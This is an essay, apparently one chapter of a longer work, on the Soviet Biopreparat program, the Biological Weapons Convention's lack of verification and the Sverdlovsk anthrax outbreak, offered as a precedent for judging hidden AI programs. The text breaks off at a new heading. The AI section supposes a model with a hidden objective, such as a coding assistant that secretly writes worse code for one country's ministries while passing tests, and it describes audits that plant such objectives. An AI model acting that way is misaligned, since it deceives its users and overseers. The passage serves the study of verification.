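# The Soviet Biopreparat program and biological weapons verification as a precedent for hidden AI programs

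## The ban on biological weapons and why purpose is hard to inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, which are microbes and toxins that a state keeps for hostile use. The Soviet Union signed it on April 10, 1972, the day it opened for signature, and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that hold the treaty's official papers, alongside the United States and the United Kingdom. A Russian deputy foreign minister later said that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program since 1946, and by the time it signed, it was already planning a larger one. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, points out that most of the institutes that broke the ban date from after the signing, when the United States had already destroyed its own stockpile. Many of them belonged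 to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency. Russia admitted the violation in 1992, and Leitenberg knew of no other case in which a superpower had confessed to breaking a postwar arms control treaty so completely.

The treaty now has 189 members, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It still has no system of verification, meaning a way to gather and judge evidence on whether members keep the agreement. This is partly for political reasons and partly because of what the treaty bans.

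### Article I and the purpose criterion

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of biological weapons in war but left states free to own them. The BWC bans the weapons themselves, which is why Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, call it a true disarmament treaty. But medicine uses the same microbes as weapons do, and no government that wanted a vaccine against a dangerous microbe would promise never to grow it. So in Article I members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. A second clause covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use. Under this purpose criterion, the treaty bans agents by type, quantity and purpose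 rather than by a fixed list.

Article I does not mention research, so a member may study a lethal organism in the laboratory as long as the work has a peaceful or protective justification. It also does not mention use, but members closed that gap at a 1996 review conference by declaring that use would violate the treaty (Rissanen, *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

A vaccine factory and a biological weapons plant can use the same equipment and the same microbe. Both can grow microbes in a fermenter, a tank with controlled conditions. For some vaccines, the staff grow the microbe that causes the disease and then kill or weaken it. An inspector on a single visit could identify the tank and the microbe correctly and still not know which kind of plant it was. To find out, the inspector would need to know how much the plant grows and for which customers, what happens to the product afterwards,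 who pays, and what orders the director holds for wartime. Equipment, knowledge or software that can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes is called dual use. According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, dual use is the reason for the treaty's "types and quantities" wording.

American intelligence had trouble judging the purpose of Soviet facilities years before there was a treaty. A 1963 estimate, quoted by Leitenberg, reported no Soviet plant for mass-producing biological agents and no evidence of a stockpile, but added that existing vaccine plants could supply such agents in quantity. These findings told Washington very little about what the Soviet Union intended.

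The main advantage of a purpose rule is that it does not go out of date. Genetic engineering hardly existed in 1972, yet Article I covers its products because the article applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged the article comprehensive enough for present and future weapons and recommended keeping it. James Revill of the UN's disarmament research institute also credits the definition by intent with having future-proofed the ban, in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024).

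Defining banned weapons by purpose makes inspection harder. An inspector can check a limit of a hundred missiles by counting them, but Article I sets no number to check and names no object whose mere presence proves a breach. The purpose criterion is only part of the problem, though. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines its weapons by intent, yet it has working inspections, with about 241 facility visits a year before the pandemic. Its negotiators added lists of chemicals and threshold quantities, so inspectors know where to go and what to measure.

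Revill doubts that the same additions would achieve as much in biology. Members might agree on a list of agents, but the negotiation would be long and any list would miss new ones. Thresholds would work even less well because microbes reproduce. Negotiators in the 1990s had already observed that a quantity under the limit could exceed it within hours. Reproduction also undermines material balance, which means checking that what a program acquired matches what it can account for. Nuclear inspectors can do this with uranium, but when the material is a living culture, a surplus or shortfall in the records proves much less. There are also very many places to inspect, since Revill counts some 17,000 institutions that published work in biology in 2022 alone.

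### What a suspicious member can do

A member that distrusts another can begin with Article V, under which members undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem. In 1986 they agreed that a consultative meeting should be held promptly when any member asks for one, but they left open who would chair it and how it would reach a decision. Cuba asked for a meeting in 1997, accusing the United States of releasing a crop pest from an aircraft over the island the previous October. Both governments presented their evidence that August, and twelve members sent in their views. Nine found that the information did not support the charge, while China and Vietnam thought no definite conclusion was possible. Rissanen's account of the episode mentions no inspection, and the members judged the evidence the two governments had presented.

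Article VI goes further by letting a member that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council, and all members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The complaint should come with "all possible evidence confirming its validity", but the best evidence of a secret program is inside the accused state. Each of the Council's five permanent members, including all three depositaries, holds a veto, so the Council could not have opened an investigation of the Soviet Union over Soviet objections. In 1991 members agreed that a request for an investigation could also go through the UN Secretary-General. Rissanen notes that no member had lodged an Article VI complaint as of 2002, partly because a formal accusation is such a political act. Russia lodged the first in 2022, with allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council did not adopt Russia's proposal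 for an investigation.

Members have also tried to keep suspicions from growing into complaints. At the 1986 review conference, held amid doubts about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, they agreed on confidence-building measures, yearly declarations that are politically but not legally binding. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists the original four. Members were to report on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease, and to encourage both the publication of relevant research and contacts between scientists. In 1991 they added three more declarations, covering national laws, vaccine factories and any past weapons or defense programs. Because only a third of members had submitted anything by March 1991, they also added a form for members with nothing to declare.

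The first Soviet return shows how little a declaration proves by itself. At the 1986 conference, the Soviet ambassador had assured the other members that his country had no biological weapons and was not working on any. Moscow filed its data on time in October 1987, naming five laboratories, all under the Ministry of Defense. The other half of the system, the institutes under nominally civilian agencies, came to light only in 1989. Nothing in the procedure could have caught the omission. Even now, the Implementation Support Unit, a four-person office in Geneva that dates from 2006, collects the returns and passes them on but has no mandate to check them. Members may also keep their reports from the public, as UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* page explains, which rules out one easy form of scrutiny.

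Declarations still have some value. A false one puts a government's account on record, but this helps investigators only if they later obtain other evidence to compare it with.

### Why there were no inspections

Soviet refusal only partly explains why the ban has no inspections, though it is a common explanation. Leitenberg notes that the Soviet Union would not consider on-site inspection under any arms agreement until 1986 and 1987, but the negotiation records show that the Western side was not asking for it in 1971.

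The treaty began as a British draft of July 1969 that covered biological weapons separately from chemical ones. That November, President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. Moscow held out for a single treaty on both kinds until March 30, 1971, when it suddenly submitted a draft on biological weapons and toxins alone. In *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, which reported the change to the White House the same day, Guhin called the Soviet text very similar to the British one and guessed that Moscow was counting on the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon.

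In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon that spring that neither draft provided for on-site verification. Both relied on complaints and investigations under UN auspices. He reported that the American agencies agreed unanimously that inspection could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". They also thought the weapons were of doubtful use, so the complaint procedure was the only attainable system "and hence adequate for these particular weapons". A treaty was also attractive because it would bind other countries to give up their programs, as the United States had already done.

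Kissinger's argument rests on two judgments. The first, that biological weapons had little military value, may have been sound for the United States, but it failed as a guide to Soviet conduct, since the Soviet leadership thought them worth a great deal of money and risk. The second, that purpose is hard to inspect, has held up much better. An inspection good enough to establish purpose would have to go deep into laboratories, records and commercial secrets, and a state that demands such access has to grant it in turn. The same difficulty applies to any dual-use technology.

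Some governments said the treaty was too weak. The UN General Assembly commended it in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, but France abstained, partly because it found the international controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham" the next year, though it mainly objected to the absence of chemical weapons. Both reactions appear in the negotiating history that the U.S. Department of State published with the treaty's text.

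Members later tried to add verification to the treaty, but the negotiations collapsed in 2001. A working group has since taken up compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. It ended its August 2026 session with five negotiating days left before it must report to a review conference in 2027, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organization. Funding is a fair measure of how far members still have to go. The entire BWC budget for 2023 was $2.1 million, by Revill's figures, while the body that polices the chemical weapons treaty spent more than $32 million in 2022 on verification and inspections alone.

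### Purpose in an AI model

Governments that worry about a rival's artificial intelligence face a version of the same problem, but seeing where it matches and where it differs requires some knowledge of how AI models work. An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long calculation. A computer turns the user's question into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into words. The weights are the numbers inside the model by which it multiplies, often hundreds of billions of them, and they determine its behavior. Engineers don't choose the weights themselves. Instead, a training program has the model guess the next word of a text, compares the guess with the real word, shifts the weights slightly toward a better guess, and repeats this a vast number of times. Further training then favors the kinds of answers and actions the developer wants.

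Anyone who has a model's weights can read every one of them but will learn very little by doing so. Ordinary software consists of instructions that a person wrote, so another person can read them and find the line that does something it shouldn't. A single weight has no such meaning. A model's knowledge and any goals it has are spread across great numbers of weights, most of which also contribute to unrelated answers. Researchers have become much better at tracing parts of the calculation and recognizing the concepts in it, but they cannot yet work out from the weights everything the model would do in the situations that matter to a worried government.

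Much of the trouble with AI is that it is dual-use. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them both for an engineer who wants to repair a program and for an intruder who wants to break into it. The model's weights are the same in both cases, and the purpose is the user's, as it is with a fermenter. Unlike a fermenter, a model can also have a hidden objective, which is a goal it acquired in training that its makers or the model itself do not disclose. For example, a programming assistant could deliberately write worse code for the ministries of one foreign country while serving every other customer well, and it would look like a good assistant in most tests.

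A model audit might expose a hidden objective by examining an AI model, and sometimes its training records, to find out what the model is disposed to do. Auditors can question the model, observe it in staged situations, study its internal calculations or search its training data. Researchers have begun to measure how well audits work by planting hidden objectives for other teams to find. Between rival states, the auditor would depend on the other side for nearly all the evidence, including the copy of the weights, the training records and the account of what the system is for. The British and American specialists who first entered Soviet institutes in 1991 similarly depended on their hosts for what they saw and for explanations of it. What can their experience, and the rest of the biological case, teach a state that must judge a rival's AI by details the rival controls?

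## How the Soviet program was hidden in civilian institutes

In the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons program was doing so badly that the military command considered ending it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for Biopreparat. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, suggests two reasons for the decline. Most senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons left little use for biological ones, and Soviet biology was far behind. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had kept genetics out of teaching and research until 1964, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Yet by the end of 1971 the leadership had approved a biological weapons program that became the largest any country has run, and it put much of the new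 work in institutes that passed as civilian.

### The decision of 1969 to 1971

Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of the two men who did most to bring this about, was a gifted biochemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. He had contacts in the West, where genetic engineering was taking shape, and could see Soviet science falling further behind. He was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that national defense required the new techniques, a long commitment and a great deal of money. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends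 at the Academy.

Ovchinnikov seems to have cared more about money for biology than about weapons. According to Leitenberg's 2013 lecture slides for the University of Maryland, three other scientists wrote the memorandum, and their motive was competition for research funds. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his coauthor much the same, adding that Ovchinnikov wanted the power to hand out grants. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten medicines but would fully support a single weapon, though Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal.

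The other man was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had run the Red Army's medical service in the Second World War and then been Stalin's health minister. He headed the General Staff directorate in charge of biological weapons, and he had to answer the officers who wanted to close his program. Ovchinnikov gave him the argument that if the Americans might use genetic engineering to make new weapons, the Soviet Union needed them too. The General Staff then replaced Smirnov's directorate with a new one, the 15th, which he led until 1985.

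They had few people to persuade. A senior General Staff officer recalled after the Cold War that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the Ministry of Defense. Once Brezhnev favored a policy, officials understood that "there is an opinion" and carried the policy out without argument. The General Staff was also worried because it thought the United States was ahead in strategic weapons and because Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969.

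Soviet distrust of President Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons strengthened the case for the program, even though reporters watched the American army destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former weapons laboratories that the United States was turning over to cancer research, and he complained that the visit had been superficial. His complaint shows that distrust, but it came too late to have influenced the Soviet decision. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had really stopped, but notes that military intelligence habitually inflated American capabilities, which helped generals win funds. Smirnov probably told his colleagues that Washington had only moved the work into private companies and universities, though no document records him saying so. The Soviet Union was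 about to hide its own program in a very similar way, in civilian institutes.

American agencies had given the Soviets some reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The CIA and the National Security Council found out early in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but concludes, from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, that it did not influence the decision. The Central Committee papers he had seen never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission proves little about 1971. According to the Federation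 of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, however, he and Zilinskas thought in their 2012 history that the campaign might have strengthened a belief Moscow already held.

The evidence about the decision is thin. The Soviet documents of those years are still secret, and most of the people who have talked were Biopreparat scientists with no access to decisions at the top. Historians can be fairly sure of the order of events and who took part, but much less sure of what each man believed.

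Zilinskas lists the prospect of secrecy among the reasons for the decision. Moscow thought it could very probably keep the program hidden, and enemies could not prepare for a weapon they didn't know about. A hidden weapon could not deter them either, but once the Soviet Union had signed the BWC, it could no longer possess biological weapons openly anyway.

### Which year Biopreparat began

Writers date Biopreparat's founding to 1971, 1973 or 1974, and each year marks a different step. In 1971 the leadership issued a top-secret edict that gave priority to modern biotechnology for military use and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Leitenberg places the Central Committee's approval of the larger program at the very end of 1971. In 1972 the Council of Ministers set up a secret interagency council, nominally under the Academy of Sciences, to advise on and supervise the work. *Factors in illicit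 bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) reports that a joint decree of the Council of Ministers and the Central Committee then established Biopreparat in 1973 as the council's industrial arm. On April 24, 1974, the government department for the microbiological industry issued the order that set up the agency as a working organization, and in June it transferred existing factories to it.

The decision came in 1971, the same year Soviet diplomats were negotiating the treaty's text. The legal act followed in 1973 and the organization itself in 1974.

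In 1974 the government also issued a public edict with measures to speed up "physical-chemical biology and biotechnology" and their use in medicine, agriculture and industry. This was a serious civilian policy that Soviet science badly needed. It also gave foreigners and ordinary citizens an innocent explanation for new institutes, new equipment and a sudden demand for young biologists.

### Structure and scale

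The program had four main parts. Three were the institutes run by the ministries of Defense, Agriculture, and Health, and the fourth and newest was Biopreparat. Institutes of the Academy of Sciences helped. The work on weapons against people was code-named Ferment, and the work on weapons against livestock and crops, Ekology.

Biopreparat is usually described as a network of 30,000 to 40,000 people, with five main institutes, three pilot plants and five dual-use factories, as well as design bureaus and instrument makers. Its best-known institutes were at Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. The Obolensk institute, near Moscow, studied bacteria. The Koltsovo institute, in Siberia, studied viruses and was later named Vector. Pasechnik directed the Leningrad institute. A fourth institute, at Lyubuchany, worked on immunology. The largest production site was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

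These figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Leitenberg's slides list four major research institutes, not five. Smithson gives about 65,000 staff for the whole Soviet program: some 30,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 in agriculture, which leaves about 10,000 elsewhere. For these numbers she relies heavily on the memoir of Ken Alibek, formerly Kanatjan Alibekov, who was Biopreparat's deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992. He was in a position to know, but there is no open archive to check his account against. The number of sites is just as uncertain. Leitenberg's 2014 testimony gives 40 to 50 facilities for the whole program, while his slides list five important sites and forty more under Biopreparat alone. The difference probably depends on whether the count includes factories that had a wartime task but made only ordinary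 goods in peacetime.

Counting the staff is similarly difficult. A technician who prepared cultures in Koltsovo belongs in the count, but he believed he was working on vaccines and did not consider himself a weapons scientist, and the managers had worked hard to maintain that belief.

### A civilian owner and real products

Biopreparat was officially a civilian organization, first under the department for the microbiological industry and later under the ministry that department grew into. Foreigners who did business with it would have met the managers of a large pharmaceutical group, and by the late 1980s Alibekov was talking to Western drug companies on its behalf. But according to Smithson, the Ministry of Defense's 15th Directorate funded Biopreparat, provided most of its staff and supervised its work. Biopreparat's first head was a major general of the reserve.

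The Soviet Union had been building military capacity into civilian microbiology plants since the late 1950s, more than a decade before the BWC, so it did not invent this arrangement to get around the treaty. Construction of a plant at Berdsk in Siberia began in 1957, and a 1958 decree created another at Omutninsk, north-east of the city of Kirov. Both passed to Biopreparat in 1974. In the 1970s, planners extended the practice from factories to research, which was becoming more important.

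Running a nominally civilian organization alongside the military one caused problems. The Ministry of Defense had never been enthusiastic about the new program, and its own scientists kept using older methods. By 1990, after nearly two decades of work, the Soviet stockpile still contained only unmodified strains. According to the slides, this was because time ran out, as the newer agents were ready for use just as the state fell apart. But the military had doubted the program from the start and probably had little reason to hurry. The civilian label also became a problem once foreigners grew suspicious, because a government can keep visitors out of a military base for national defense, but it is much harder to explain why a medical institute should be closed to them.

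Biopreparat's civilian products were real. Many of its plants made human and veterinary medicines for the home market and for export, and by 1988 the agency controlled the domestic production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential drugs. An inspector who asked for a list of customers would have received an accurate one. The civilian products hid only how much of the staff, space and equipment served other purposes. In the research institutes, civilian projects made up about 15 percent of the work, according to the University of Maryland slides, and managers kept them going partly to have something to tell the local population.

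Making real medicines was perhaps the cheapest way to hide the program, because the country needed them anyway. It was also the hardest cover to disprove, since an investigator who found real vaccines still had to establish how much spare capacity the institute had and why.

### Legends

Each site also had a prepared cover story, called a legend. Biopreparat's institutes had two. The open legend was that the institute did civilian research. An employee who noticed things that did not fit, such as guards at the next building, could in time learn the closed legend, that the institute was secretly developing defenses against biological attack. Officials called this defensive work the "Fifth Problem". Very few people went on to learn that the institute was developing biological weapons.

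The closed legend, that the institutes did defensive research, was the cleverer of the two cover stories. Such research is legal under the BWC, and any government might reasonably keep it secret. A curious employee who saw through the first story therefore found a second that sounded like a confession and explained the secrecy and the guards without revealing anything illegal.

Military sites also had cover stories. In the late 1940s the Ministry of Defense set up an institute in an old infantry school in Sverdlovsk. Its stated purpose was military hygiene, but it contained development laboratories and production equipment. When anthrax escaped from the site in 1979 and killed people downwind, the authorities blamed tainted meat. Individual rooms and machines needed cover stories too, and the staff prepared a new set before the first foreign visits in 1991. Institutes used post office box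 numbers as addresses (Biopreparat's was A-1063), scientists lived in closed towns that no map showed, and Politburo papers referred to biological weapons as "special problems".

Once a cover story, or legend, is in place, nobody can safely stop telling it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes Kremlin papers that show this almost day by day. On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft resolution that proposed telling the West the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Five days later the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident at the military compound, and that an exchange would contradict everything Moscow had said about never having had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording,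 calling it an unfortunate ambiguity. Two Central Committee officials still complained that he had no right to disclose such information.

Karpov does not seem to have been deceived. Later that year, after the Americans and British had formally protested, Alibekov brought him the reply that the weapons officials had drafted. According to the slides, Karpov told him that he knew "none of what is written here is true". Karpov was a diplomat, and his ministry still had to present the reply.

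### Clearances and compartments

The Soviet Union classified its biological weapons program more highly than its nuclear one because only the biological program was about to become illegal. People who needed to know the biological program's purpose received a special permit called the F clearance. At Vector, only 30 of 4,200 employees had it.

Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of access. Recruits at the first level studied, for example, how a virus causes disease, and heard nothing about weapons. At the second, they were told that the research would help defend the country against an aggressive American program. Only at the third did their superiors tell them that the work was offensive, and at the fourth they heard about particular weapons and how some of them were connected. One scientist vomited within minutes of learning about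 the program. The slides list three levels, but the two accounts agree in substance because Smithson divides the people who knew the truth into two groups.

Laboratories kept their work as secret from one another as from outsiders, and few people knew everything their own institute did. Managers told newcomers not to discuss their work with scientists in neighboring rooms, which struck them as odd because such discussion is a normal part of research. Two KGB departments in each institute handled security, documents and all communications.

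Some employees must have guessed what the work was for. Domaradskij remarked, in effect, that only an infant could have failed to see it. His remark is hard to weigh because he was a senior insider, and scientists who claim to have known nothing have an obvious interest in saying so. The compartments could protect the program even if people guessed, because an employee with a strong suspicion but no documents could tell an outsider very little that a ministry could not deny.

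The General Staff was compartmentalized too. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior planners about Soviet strategy. The two volumes that resulted do not contain the words "biology" or "biological". Zilinskas takes this as a sign that only a handful of officers ever knew about the program. He partly concedes that the men interviewed may have preferred to say nothing, since Pasechnik had defected by then and some of them must have heard about it.

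According to the slides, only four men knew everything: Mikhail Gorbachev, Yazov, the KGB chief Vladimir Kryuchkov and Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member for the defense industry. The Military-Industrial Commission presumably knew as well. Yet when Gorbachev asked Zaikov for a history of the program, Zaikov sent him a letter, dated May 15, 1990, that Hoffman describes as very selective. Accounts differ on how much Gorbachev already knew. Smithson, relying largely on Alibek, says that in 1987 he approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for new agents and plants. Hoffman finds his role before the letter unclear. Leitenberg considers it certain from the Politburo's papers that Gorbachev knew of the illegal program during the talks of 1990 and 1991, when he repeatedly denied it to Western leaders.

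Compartmentalization kept the program secret for a long time, but it also excluded anyone who might have questioned its purpose. No parliament or independent auditor reviewed the program, and the 15th Directorate, the Military-Industrial Commission and two or three Central Committee officials set its policy. Leitenberg sees a huge research effort and production capacity, but weak means of reaching the United States with the weapons and no known plan for using them. He suspects that the acquisition program had run out of control. Plans may exist in archives that no outsider has seen.

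### What the staff heard about America

Every former scientist whom Zilinskas and his coauthor interviewed had attended briefings where KGB officers said that the United States was doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. The officers never offered evidence. Some listeners found the talks crude, but others, especially the military scientists, may well have believed them.

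What scientists heard about the BWC depended on where they worked. Those at the Ministry of Defense knew that the treaty existed, and their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about it. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the treaty had entered into force, but it printed neither Article I nor Article II, which requires members to destroy their weapons. A biologist who read the paper every day could not have compared his work with the text.

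Outsiders could not see these briefings, but they would have met scientists who believed them. A scientist who sincerely believes that he is defending his country will say so convincingly, and an interviewer looking for signs of lying will not find any. The program also harmed its own staff. Smithson describes people with good pay, special shops and holidays who had moral objections to their work but were afraid to leave. They had no free press or court to turn to. The program came to depend on the loyalty of people it had misled, and the most damaging disclosures eventually came from inside.

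### Factories waiting for an order

The part of the program meant to produce weapons in a major war did very little in peacetime. At least seven or eight plants had what Soviet planners called mobilization capacity, lines ready to switch to military production on an order from Moscow. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have begun producing agents by the thousands of tons within a year. Some were ordinary factories that made civilian goods in the meantime. A special bureau that the Ministry of Defense had founded in 1958 was responsible for keeping the military sections of such plants in working order, and most of its key staff moved to Biopreparat in 1974.

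A visitor to one of these plants would have seen a factory with more room and equipment than it seemed to need, which was common in a planned economy. Only an instruction kept in a safe identified it as a weapons plant. Idle capacity also reduced the need for a stockpile, which would have been hard to explain as civilian, because a government with its factories intact could replace its stored weapons within months. From November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying the stocks while keeping the rest of the program, because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors into the country. The destruction seems to have begun only in late 1989.

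This capacity was expensive because the state paid, year after year, for buildings, machinery and trained people that produced nothing, in an economy short of all three. The capacity also left more physical traces than any other part of the concealment. Buildings reinforced against attack and safety equipment far beyond what the current product requires remain after the paperwork is gone, and Western visitors later noticed both.

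### The core and the periphery

Most of what the world knows about the program concerns Biopreparat, because the defectors and the scientists who gave interviews had worked there, and foreigners eventually got into its institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits to Soviet and Russian sites, thought this gave a misleading picture. His chapter *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) placed Biopreparat "at the periphery of the programme". It gave the program respectability, expertise and money, and it could pass technology on to the military. The core was the Ministry of Defense, with its institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad), and inspectors never got into those institutes.

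Kelly's view that Biopreparat was peripheral fits the lines of authority. The 15th Directorate gave the orders, the military ran the test site on an island in the Aral Sea, and the stockpiled weapons came from the older military tradition. The view fits less well with Biopreparat's size, which was perhaps twice that of the 15th Directorate in staff. It fits least well with production, because the Ministry of Defense closed its Sverdlovsk plant after the 1979 accident and the work moved to Biopreparat's facility at Stepnogorsk. Biopreparat then held much of the wartime capacity, and was peripheral only in that others decided its purpose. Kelly had also not been allowed to see the military core of the program.

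An assessor who knew everything about Biopreparat would have known about its research and much of its production capacity, but not about the targets, war plans and stored weapons, which come closest to proving purpose. The Soviet Union had placed its most ambiguous activities where outsiders might look and kept the unambiguous ones within the military.

### What Russian officials say now

Russia later went back on its 1992 admission. According to Zilinskas, the official position since Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999 has been that the Soviet Union carried out only defensive research that the BWC allows. The officers who ran the program have spoken or written about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Russia has also never given the other members of the treaty an adequate account of the past program, although the yearly declarations include a form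 for one.

The defensive account has some truth in it. Soviet military scientists did develop vaccines, often in the same institutes that worked on weapons. After they introduced an anthrax vaccine for livestock, farm animal deaths from the disease fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. A Russian official can honestly cite such work. Zilinskas quotes an interview in which the current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute praised him for convincing the leadership that the country needed "biosecurity". The director also mentioned three joint decrees, of 1973, 1981 and 1985, and the ministries and five Academy institutes that carried them out. Western historians describe the same decrees and much the same institutions as the weapons program.

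There is strong evidence against the Russian position on the program's purpose. Defensive research needs only small quantities of an agent, not factories that can produce thousands of tons. Even in his selective letter of May 1990, Zaikov told Gorbachev that by 1985 the Ministry of Defense had twelve agents prepared for use "and means for using them". Retaliation in kind doesn't explain the program either, because the United States had destroyed its stocks before the expansion began.

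The three military institutes have remained closed to outsiders. In 2012 Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought that parts of an offensive program might be continuing there, though they allowed that the truth could be better than people feared. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they also found that Russia had made it a crime to disclose information about the former offensive program, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there never was one.

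## How the program was discovered

The outside world first heard of the Soviet program in October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés printed a short, unconfirmed report that a germ accident in Russia had killed thousands. Early in 1980 the newspaper placed the accident in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals, and dated it to April 1979. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects 32 documents on the affair, most of them from American intelligence agencies. The earliest contain very little information. In October 1979 the CIA had an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths, but its analysts thought the account too weak to prove that the Soviets were storing a weapon.

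The analysts then went back to satellite photographs and intercepted messages from the previous spring, which showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the defense minister. Four Soviet informants supplied more information. The most useful, according to Smithson, was a doctor who had talked to colleagues treating the patients. The symptoms did not fit anthrax from eating infected meat or touching a sick animal, and several of the dead were military reservists who had been at the site.

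In March 1980 the American agencies reached a joint judgment in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The committee blamed an accident at the military site. It argued that so many people had died that the site must have held more of the agent than peaceful work could require, which was the test in Article I of the BWC. Most of the committee saw a "high probability" of an active weapons program at Sverdlovsk. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

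### Tainted meat

The Soviet government answered that people had eaten infected meat. The official news agency, Tass, accused Washington of spreading lies to speed up the arms race, and Soviet medical and veterinary journals repeated the infected-meat explanation in 1980. The fullest version came in 1986, when Soviet officials invited Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime campaigner against biological weapons, to Moscow. He met four doctors who had worked on the outbreak, one of them a deputy health minister, and recorded what they told him in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986).

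According to the doctors, fodder was short after a wet summer in 1978, so the authorities sold private livestock owners a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. One plant near the city had not sterilized its product properly. A 29-ton lot from that plant went on sale on March 25, 1979, and sold out in four days. In the doctors' account, animals fell ill, their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat, and 96 people caught anthrax, of whom 64 died. The doctors said they had found the same strain in the feed, the meat and the victims.

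Much of this was true or at least likely. Anthrax was common in the region, with 156 known outbreaks among animals in the previous thirty years, and the doctors gave Meselson original posters from April 1979 that warned people against uninspected meat. But he could not check the most important parts. He wrote "(how?)" in his notes beside the estimate that hundreds or even thousands had eaten infected meat. The doctors also told him, falsely, that no military personnel had fallen ill and that the lungs of the dead showed no damage.

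Meselson thought the story "seemed to hang together" and asked for an independent investigation. American officials who heard about the trip thought he had not pressed hard enough. In April 1988 two of the Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States, and Meselson called it completely plausible. A month later CIA analysts listed weaknesses in the Soviet account in a secret paper. One was its explanation that most victims were men because the head of a household gets the largest portion of meat.

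The sceptics had better reasons than the outcome suggests. The informants were mostly repeating what others had told them, and an American professor who had lived in Sverdlovsk that spring had noticed nothing unusual. The deaths had also continued for nearly two months. Experts then believed that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within days, so government analysts supposed that some victims had breathed in the spores and others had later eaten contaminated meat. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal cases in the informants' reports, which made him doubt the reports as a whole. Even if anthrax had leaked from a military laboratory, it might have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows.

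The same American agencies also accused the Soviet Union's allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". Meselson helped to show that the samples were bee droppings. In the mid-1980s, a scientist outside government had no good way of knowing that this charge was false and the charge of a Soviet biological weapons program was true, because most of the evidence for both was secret.

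### Mapping the victims

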